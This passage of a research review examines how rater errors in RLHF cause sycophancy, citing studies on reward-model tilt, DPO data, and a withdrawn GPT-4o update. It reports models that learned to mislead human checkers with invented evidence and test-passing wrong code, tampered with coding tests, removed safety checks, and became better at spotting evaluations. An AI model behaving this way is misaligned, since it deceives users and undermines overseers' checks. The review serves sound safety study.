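When probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees that a bias of 0.41 will produce a tilt towards agreement if the reward model's average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. A less accurate reward model may still have the tilt, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

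### Testing the tilt on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for the tilt in three open reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from an existing sycophancy test based on factual questions. In some, the user suggested an answer but said they were not sure. In others, the user replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then compared the two groups' average rewards.

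The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, which gave the policy an incentive to confirm a mistake in those cases. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and used a different language model to write ordinary answers. When a reward model chose the best of N answers, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The tilt came from answers that other models wrote on instruction, but it still predicted which way selection would push the new model's ordinary answers.

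An existing model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF. Sycophancy can increase even if most prompts tilt towards correction. When the tilt is the same for every answer to a prompt, strong pressure makes the policy agree on nearly all prompts tilted towards agreement and on almost none of the rest. If 35% of prompts tilt towards agreement, the overall rate of agreement would approach 35%. That rate would be higher than before for a model that started at 20% and lower for one that started at 50%. The comparison doesn't show that this caused the PPO model's increase, because many other things can change during training.

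The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the drift. Instructions to support the user may also make answers warmer or more assertive. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that part of the measured tilt may reflect style. In one of their sample prompts, the user suggests that the assistant's favourite colour is blue, which is not really a false claim, and in one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If the total includes those prompts, some of the agreement was harmless or even correct.

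More importantly, the experiments start with finished reward models. Nobody traced the tilts back to particular raters or calculated $B$ from the labels behind these models. The results therefore support only the theory's link from rewards to behaviour. The link from raters to rewards rests on the mathematics and on separate evidence that raters modestly favour agreement.

### A tilt without biased raters

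The theory treats each prompt separately, as if raters had compared answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them on that prompt. Real models generalise from other prompts, and this can produce sycophancy even when the preference data contains no visible bias towards agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B, an open model, abandoned a correct answer to a multiple-choice question after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO.

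Only 4% of the DPO data consisted of conversations with more than one turn. The researchers found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false claim. For about half of the pairs, the developers had labelled answers from Qwen3-32B as better than answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B without anyone judging them. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. With the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%.

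Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests that small differences across the whole dataset carried the signal. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports that an AI judge and several probes of the model's internal activity found hardly any sycophantic signal in the data.

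These experiments involve no human raters, but they raise a concern about human labels. Raters may prefer a larger model's answers because those answers are better. If larger models also tend to give in to users more, sensible labels could pass on that habit, and counting how often raters chose the answer that agreed with the user would not reveal it.

The effect depends on the data and the test. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B with mathematical and medical questions and increasingly forceful objections. They found a much smaller rise in sycophancy during DPO, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Both groups found that sycophancy fell slightly in another open model, Tülu 3 8B, during its original DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu's preference pairs with pairs from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

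### A penalty on agreement

Noise-robust losses can strengthen a majority preference even when the majority is wrong. Shapira and colleagues instead propose changing the reward for one specific behaviour. On prompts with a false claim, they subtract a penalty from every answer that agrees:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections. In the example with a constant advantage of 0.41, the penalty is 0.41, and agreement stays at 30% no matter how strong the pressure is. When rewards vary, the penalty has to change with the pressure. In the case with a few persuasive agreeing answers, the penalty would be zero at $k = 1$, where agreement falls without one, and 0.53 at $k = 2$.

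Of all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the base policy did, this one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change their odds relative to one another. The relative odds of the corrections don't change either, so a clear correction can keep its advantage over a muddled one. But the method only prevents preference training from making the model agree more often, so a model that was already sycophantic before that training, as the models in Yang and colleagues' tests were, would stay that way.

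Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. However, agreement can rise on some prompts even when the average does not. Suppose 35% of prompts have a tilt of 0.41 towards agreement, the rest have an equal tilt towards correction, and agreement starts at 30% in both groups. At $k = 1$, agreement rises to 39% on the first group and falls to 22% on the second. The average falls to 28%, so the single penalty would be zero, although the policy has become more sycophantic on the first group.

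Either version needs a detector for answers that agree with the user and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Agreement can be subtle, for instance when an answer includes only the facts that suit the user, and a policy optimized against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It remains unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

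### Why would raters share a bias?

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the people who write the prompts also label the answers.

Suppose 20% of people hold a misconception and choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses that answer 10% of the time. Independent raters would then choose the agreeing answer in 24% of comparisons, a tilt of 1.15 towards correction. If only people who hold the misconception ask the question, and they label the answers themselves, they would choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, a tilt of 1.39 the other way. The votes on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions,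 fit this pattern but don't prove that it explains them. A direct test would be to give the same pairs of answers to the prompt's author and to an independent rater.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose the strain of the work as another shared cause of bias. Raters who spend weeks on distressing material may all begin to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Unlike the errors of raters who are merely tired and careless, these preferences would shift in the same direction, so averaging the labels would not remove the change.

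The effect on the labels is the share of judgements made under strain multiplied by the size of the shift. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The fitted reward difference is only 0.12, which increases the odds of the comforting answer by 13% when $\beta = 1$ but more than triples them when $\beta = 0.1$.

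Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The margin of error on a vote share would be about 14 percentage points instead of 3, so nobody could distinguish a 3-point shift from chance on one comparison. The correlation doesn't cause the bias or change its average size, since independent raters would produce the same reward difference if strain affected each of them in the same way.

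All these values are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material. Some of these workers may also label preferences, and preference prompts can involve abuse or self-harm. However, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference labels.

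If the strain of reading distressing material leads raters to prefer validating answers, that preference should grow with exposure. The resulting models should also be unusually comforting on prompts about grief or loneliness, but not on neutral questions. A general increase in warmth would suggest another cause, such as a deliberate design choice. The strain explanation would also lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

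The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 on 200 prompts. It could show whether the measurements work, but not whether strain affects human raters, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in Tülu's DPO data. Testing that properly would require either individual raters' labels in the order they made them, with a record of what each rater had seen before, or an experiment that varies the raters' working conditions.

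## Do trained models show the raters' mistakes?

A model trained on fallible labels won't necessarily pick up the raters' mistakes. The training may be too light to pass them on, or other rewards may outweigh them. The most direct test is to train a model on approval from fallible raters and then have people judge its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that training made wrong answers more convincing but barely increased the number of right ones. A later critique traced part of this result to flaws in the experiment.

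### Training on fallible approval

Wen and colleagues reasoned that if the training reward has the same weaknesses as hurried raters, a policy that learns to exploit the reward will also fool people. They tested this on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the question-answering task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on about 39,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

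The researchers had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on how raters check programs. In a pilot study, raters usually ran a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). The rule is a reasonable stand-in for a hurried rater, but a model trained on this incomplete check may learn something different from what it would learn from real labels.

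New raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written them. For question answering, 35 raters had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All raters earned more for correct verdicts. They rated how confident they were that each answer was correct, in steps of 25 percentage points, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

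| | Question answering, task-specific reward model | Question answering, general reward model | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. That comparison is slightly unfair to them, because being unsure about a correct answer counted as rejecting it.

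The raters were at least as careful when judging the model after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on question answering in both cases, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result.

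Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within an answer, and raters noticed. After training, it argued more consistently, and the evidence it invented, including statistics, was more believable. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the rater found an error only in the untrained model's program.

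Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in accepted wrong answers was much smaller. The gap between the reward and the truth therefore seems to have made the models misleading, since reinforcement learning by itself did not.

### The dispute over the question-answering results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the question-answering code with the general reward model and found two serious problems. The code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens before giving it to the policy, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could not check the policy's answers.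 In the reruns, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the other changes but again gave the policy shortened passages and the reward model none, accuracy hardly rose above guessing. However, it no longer fell as the reward increased, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the prompt.

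According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters also lack the time or information to check everything. That is true of many labelling jobs, and few people could read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But the raters in the study, unlike the reward model, could search the passage, and the original paper did not mention the missing text.

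The critique seriously weakens the claim that RLHF failed to improve question answering. It leaves open whether training made wrong answers more convincing, because the critics did not repeat the human study. Both effects could occur together. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected experiment, while the share of wrong answers that raters accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original one. Wrong answers that raters accept would then fall from about 24% to 20% of all answers, although the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

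The programming results have held up better, partly because the critics tested them less. The critics found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain the model without these limits.

Both tasks are therefore limited as evidence about rater error. The question-answering rewards came from human judgements, but the models lacked the text they needed. The programming task was mostly workable, but a fixed rule determined its reward. Together, the results make it likely that optimizing against an incomplete check produces errors that people who check the same way overlook. It is still unclear how strongly ordinary preference labels have this effect.

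### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed its release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 2025). In a later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy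 in check", and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

A simple calculation shows how an added signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.6 above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 1.4 above the correction. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the correction still leads by 0.20. At 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a base policy that gives both answers equally often, the odds would go from about seven to one for the correction to seven to one for agreement. (OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or scores.)

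OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new model. OpenAI gave this result more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

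The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same kind of approval that had helped to train the model. If users like being flattered, a more flattering model will do better in such a trial. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

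The case shows that a developer can ship a sycophantic model while its approval figures look good, but it can't show how much rater error contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. It is also unclear from the two accounts how new that signal was, because the earlier one describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of training.

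Thumbs data also differs from the labels in a preference dataset. Users choose whether to click, they rate answers to their own questions, and they usually see only one answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production models to mislead people, but they consider optimizing for hired raters' feedback importantly different. OpenAI did not disclose whether the primary reward signal included labels from hired raters. If it did, those labels may have helped restrain the sycophancy.

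### Sycophancy before preference training

Most of the models that researchers have been able to test at each stage of training don't become much more sycophantic during preference training. We would expect a large increase if raters' mistakes were the main source of sycophancy. The table shows the scores that Yang and colleagues measured at four points in the training of three open models. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

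| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
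| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The models learned most of their flattery in personal advice during supervised fine-tuning, but the base models already tended to side with the user's opinion. They agreed with the user more than 70% of the time on a test that offers two positions, where a neutral model would agree about 50% of the time. This makes sense for models trained to continue text, because a passage that begins with someone's background and beliefs often goes on to express views that fit them.

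The largest increase after fine-tuning came in OLMo 3's last training stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, where no rater judges the answers. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in that stage. Preference training raised no score by more than 7.2 points.

The fine-tuning data may explain some of the early sycophancy. The datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal pattern for sycophancy were often about personas, with named individuals and words such as "glad" and "pleased". The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training. Older models wrote many of these examples, so the sycophancy could have come from those models' own preference training. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a Stanford dataset of human preferences activated the pattern. It did so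 less than the newer models' fine-tuning data or preference data.

In all three model families, however, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did. This fits the modest preference for agreement in human labels, though AI judges supplied many of the labels here. It suggests that preference training can push models towards sycophancy even when other effects of the training hide this in the final score.

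### Yielding to pressure or just changing the answer?

The base models' high scores for giving up correct answers may be partly misleading, since a model can also change its answer for no good reason. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, controlled for this across 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. They showed each checkpoint a short moral scenario, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, along with a verdict that the assistant had supposedly already given. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers measured capitulation as

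$$S = P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{opposing opinion}) - P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{neutral remark})$$

At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict after a neutral remark 46% of the time. A test without the neutral remark as a control would count many of those changes as sycophancy. However, $S$ measures how easily a model yields, not how often it yields wrongly. The researchers tested every scenario with both verdicts, so a model that dropped a bad verdict under pressure also got a higher score.

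Even with the control, most of the models yielded to pressure before any fine-tuning or preference training, but the behaviour appeared at different times. In OLMo 3 7B, $S$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when its developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from the earliest available checkpoint. Apertus 8B mostly resisted until supervised fine-tuning, which raised $S$ from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 models, the median change in $S$ between the base and released versions was 0.11, with increases in some models and decreases in others.

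Later training had a clearer effect on which questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai predicted the released model's pattern from earlier checkpoints and measured how much each checkpoint reduced the error, beyond what its answers without pressure already showed. For the standard version of OLMo 3 7B, the checkpoint after fine-tuning removed 53% of the error and the one after preference training removed 92%, so preference training changed the pattern considerably. It hardly changed the pattern in the version trained to reason at length, where the figures were 89% and 91%. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the error, compared with 19% for a different model built on the same base.

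An average score can thus stay the same while a model becomes more resistant on some questions and less on others. Rater error might contribute to such shifts, for instance if raters share a misconception. But the study did not compare the patterns with any labels, and a checkpoint from late in training will resemble the released model regardless of the labels.

### When the labels favour correction

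Preference training can also increase sycophancy without any mistake in the labels. OLMo 3 gave in to users more often after DPO, mainly because of pairs in which a large model had written the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer. To check whether the data rewarded agreement, Blank and colleagues had an AI judge find the pairs in which exactly one answer endorsed a premise in the user's prompt. The endorsing answer was preferred 87.3% of the time when the premise was true, but only 10.6% of the time when it was false. The lower rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.13 in favour of correction.

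The model became more willing to drop a correct answer when a user objected, even though labels like these should discourage agreement with false claims. Accepting a false premise in a user's prompt is not quite the same as giving in to an objection, but the result shows that accurate labels on visible falsehoods don't guarantee that a model will keep a correct answer when challenged.

Contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones, as DPO does, also seems to matter. When the researchers trained the same starting model only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. Six other methods that contrast the two kinds of answer raised it at least as much as DPO did. The policy apparently learned how the large model differed from the small one, including a greater readiness to give in, which few of the individual answers showed.

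### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

How often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects depends heavily on the test. After preference training, OLMo 3 7B did so 32% of the time in Blank and colleagues' test and 64% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test. Blank and colleagues used only questions that all of their models could answer, and short challenges such as "Are you sure?". Yang and colleagues escalated their objections, eventually citing sources. In Blank and colleagues' test, every model gave in more often when the user named a specific wrong answer.

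A model can also do well on one kind of sycophancy and poorly on another. Of Yang and colleagues' three models, the released SmolLM3 gave up correct answers least often (42.6%), but it sided with users' opinions almost as often as the other two. Siding with an opinion is also less clearly a failure, since the questions have no agreed answer and the test makes the model choose a side.

The scores of these small open models can't be applied to the much larger commercial ones. Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in more than smaller ones, but the commercial models also go through additional training that might raise or lower their sycophancy. Developers' own figures can be compared with independent ones only if both tests use the same questions and objections, because changing the test alone can double the score.

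## Does a habit learned from rater mistakes spread to other behaviour?

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and raters often prefer answers that agree. A model trained on their labels might learn only to agree with similar mistakes, such as wrong claims about other countries' capitals. It might learn to please users in general, and so also praise weak essays and drop correct answers when users object. Or its wider character might change, so that it lies, cheats or gives harmful advice even when this pleases nobody.

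Models repeat flaws that training rewards, and there is good evidence that some of these flaws grow into broader habits. Wider changes in a model's character have mostly followed training on deliberately wrong or harmful answers. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on natural rater errors and then measured unrelated traits, so the argument that ordinary preference data can also cause such changes rests on comparisons with other kinds of training.

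### Why a mistake might spread, or stay where it is

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a single tendency can fit many labels. Suppose that each label favouring agreement with a mistaken user moves the model one unit towards agreement on its own prompt and 0.1 units on every other prompt with a mistaken user. After 100 such labels on different prompts, the model has moved 10 units towards agreement on a prompt of this kind that it has never seen. In this example, most of what the model has learned is a general tendency to agree, not something about particular facts.

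Correct labels move the model the other way. If raters choose agreement on 60 of the 100 prompts and the correction on 40, the model moves only 2 units towards agreement on a new prompt. If they choose agreement on 10, it moves towards correction by 8 units on new prompts and by about 7 even on the 10 mislabelled ones. With a spillover of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model would repeat the raters' mistakes without acquiring a habit, because it would move 0.2 units towards agreement on each mislabelled prompt but 0.8 units towards correction on new ones.

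A model can also learn a habit from only part of the data. If raters are wrong mainly about claims that are hard to check, the model may learn to correct mistakes that are easy to check and accept those that are not. The correct labels fit this rule too, because they mostly concern claims that are easy to check.

A rewarded mistake can change a model's character only if some disposition links the mistake to quite different behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that such dispositions come from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice can strengthen a malicious character, because strengthening it makes the bad advice more probable. The model then also shows more of that character's other behaviour.

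The OpenAI researchers tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature in GPT-4o was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it reduced malicious answers in models trained on bad advice. If their explanation is right, ordinary rater mistakes should be less likely to change a model's character, because a friendly answer with a factual error doesn't suggest a malicious author.

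### From a rewarded mistake to a habit

Wang and colleagues describe a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that trained on coding tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. The lenient grader resembles a rater who overlooks a mistake, but it missed the tampering every time, whereas human raters would probably catch some cases.

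Two earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues cite suggest that a model can learn a general habit of exploiting rewards. Kei and colleagues (2024) found that encouraging a model to exploit flawed rewards could make it do the same on tasks it had not trained on. Denison and colleagues (2024) started training with sycophancy and tested whether the model would go on to tamper with its own reward. They found that fairly overt exploits generalized to some extent to subtler and more elaborate ones. Both experiments rewarded exploits on purpose, so they show that this spread is possible but not how likely it is when most labels favour the honest answer.

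A habit can also build up from a slight tendency across many labels, as sycophancy did in OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 preference pairs to reach the sycophancy of the original DPO run. As the amount of data increased, sycophancy grew in much the same way as the model's success at learning the preferences. Filtering the data barely reduced this sycophancy, although in earlier work the same filter had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by removing 30,000 pairs. OLMo 3's labels did not come from raters, but if a rater bias were spread as thinly, removing the worst labels would do little to reduce it.

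### Warmth and accuracy

Raters seem to reward a gentle manner in personal advice, so it matters whether changing a model's manner can also change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They checked a sample of 50, then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm versions. The training data included no rater judgements and was not meant to contain any mistakes.

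The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The size of the gap depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
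| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. That presumably describes particular models and conditions, because the average increase on plain questions was between 4.9 and 8.6 points on each of the four tests.)

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score. The warm models' errors therefore seem to come more from using knowledge less reliably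 in open conversation than from losing it.

The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Training on tone affected the models' accuracy and how often they agreed with users, which supports the idea of a general habit, but it did not cause a general breakdown in their behaviour.

The result carries over to preference data only in part. Every training answer was warm, and no example taught the models to prefer a blunt correction to a warm mistake, whereas many labels in preference data do teach this. However, the effect did not depend on wrong answers, so correcting every factual mistake in the labels might not prevent it. A model could still learn to be less accurate if raters reward warmth for good reasons.

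It is not clear why warmer models make more errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model may learn this trade-off from ordinary text. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier preference training. The results can't separate these explanations because all five models had been through instruction tuning before the experiment. If the second is right, the experiment may have brought out a habit that raters had already helped to create.

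### When does a model's wider character change?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write the training answers, with instructions to make them either obviously or subtly wrong. They then asked the trained models 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

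Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This could be a concern for preference data, since raters are most likely to miss subtle mistakes. But every answer in these datasets was wrong, and a model had written it to be wrong.

Rewards can have the same effect without any bad answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with graders that gave high scores to inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned in several fields. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Training with graders is closer to RLHF, in which the reward model also supplies only a score. But these graders were designed to reward inaccuracy, while human raters reward it only when they miss it or like something else about the answer.

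The evidence is less clear for training on exploits. The o3-mini model that cheated on coding tests gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, and neither did a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of similar cheating. But both models more often claimed results from tools they didn't have and removed safety checks when this helped them reach a goal. The GPT-4o version also invented more facts about events it could not know about. However, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on reward exploits did make models generally misaligned, so the outcome probably depends on the models and tests.

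Training a model to please users seems to have a smaller effect on its other behaviour. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on sycophantic answers, then tested the models' truthfulness, willingness to lie, responses to harmful requests and answers to open-ended questions about values and power. The measures of misalignment rose by less than five percentage points.

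The same training did make three of the four models in one test significantly better at telling whether a prompt was written in the style of an AI researcher or an ordinary user. Baek and colleagues measured this by first teaching the models to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when a prompt looked like an evaluation, and then counting the hints. They suggest that training a model to meet people's expectations may make it more sensitive to whether someone is testing it. If so, sycophancy could have side effects that tests for malice or dishonesty would miss.

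The constructed sycophantic answers were a much more uniform flaw than raters' modest preference for agreement, yet training on them changed the misalignment scores very little. Ordinary labels therefore seem unlikely to make a model broadly misaligned by teaching it to flatter. The main reservation is that these models learned by imitation, which affected OLMo 3's sycophancy less than DPO did, so preference training might also have stronger side effects.

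### When most of the data is correct

Raters usually make mistakes on a minority of pairs, so mixtures of good and bad data are more relevant than wholly bad datasets. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers with different shares of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code answers were insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad answers, although at that level the models still gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions.

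The 25% share of harmful advice in the mixtures measures something different from the error rate of about 16% that agreement among InstructGPT's raters implies, though the two figures are fairly close. The model was trained to copy the harmful advice. A wrong preference label may only favour the slightly worse of two well-meant answers, and it makes that answer more likely only relative to the other.

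The number of bad examples is also a poor predictor of their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, training on one 5% subset of the bad advice produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced 20%. Two preference datasets with the same error rate could therefore have different effects on a model's character, depending on which pairs the raters got wrong.

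After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, further training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated its malicious answers, and correct health advice worked almost as well. This suggests that the many correct labels in a preference dataset would help prevent rater mistakes from changing a model's general behaviour.

But correct data does not always remove the problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical or sports advice did not eliminate misalignment, and that the subject of the advice mattered far more than whether these conversations were added. They may do little because they don't contradict the bad advice.

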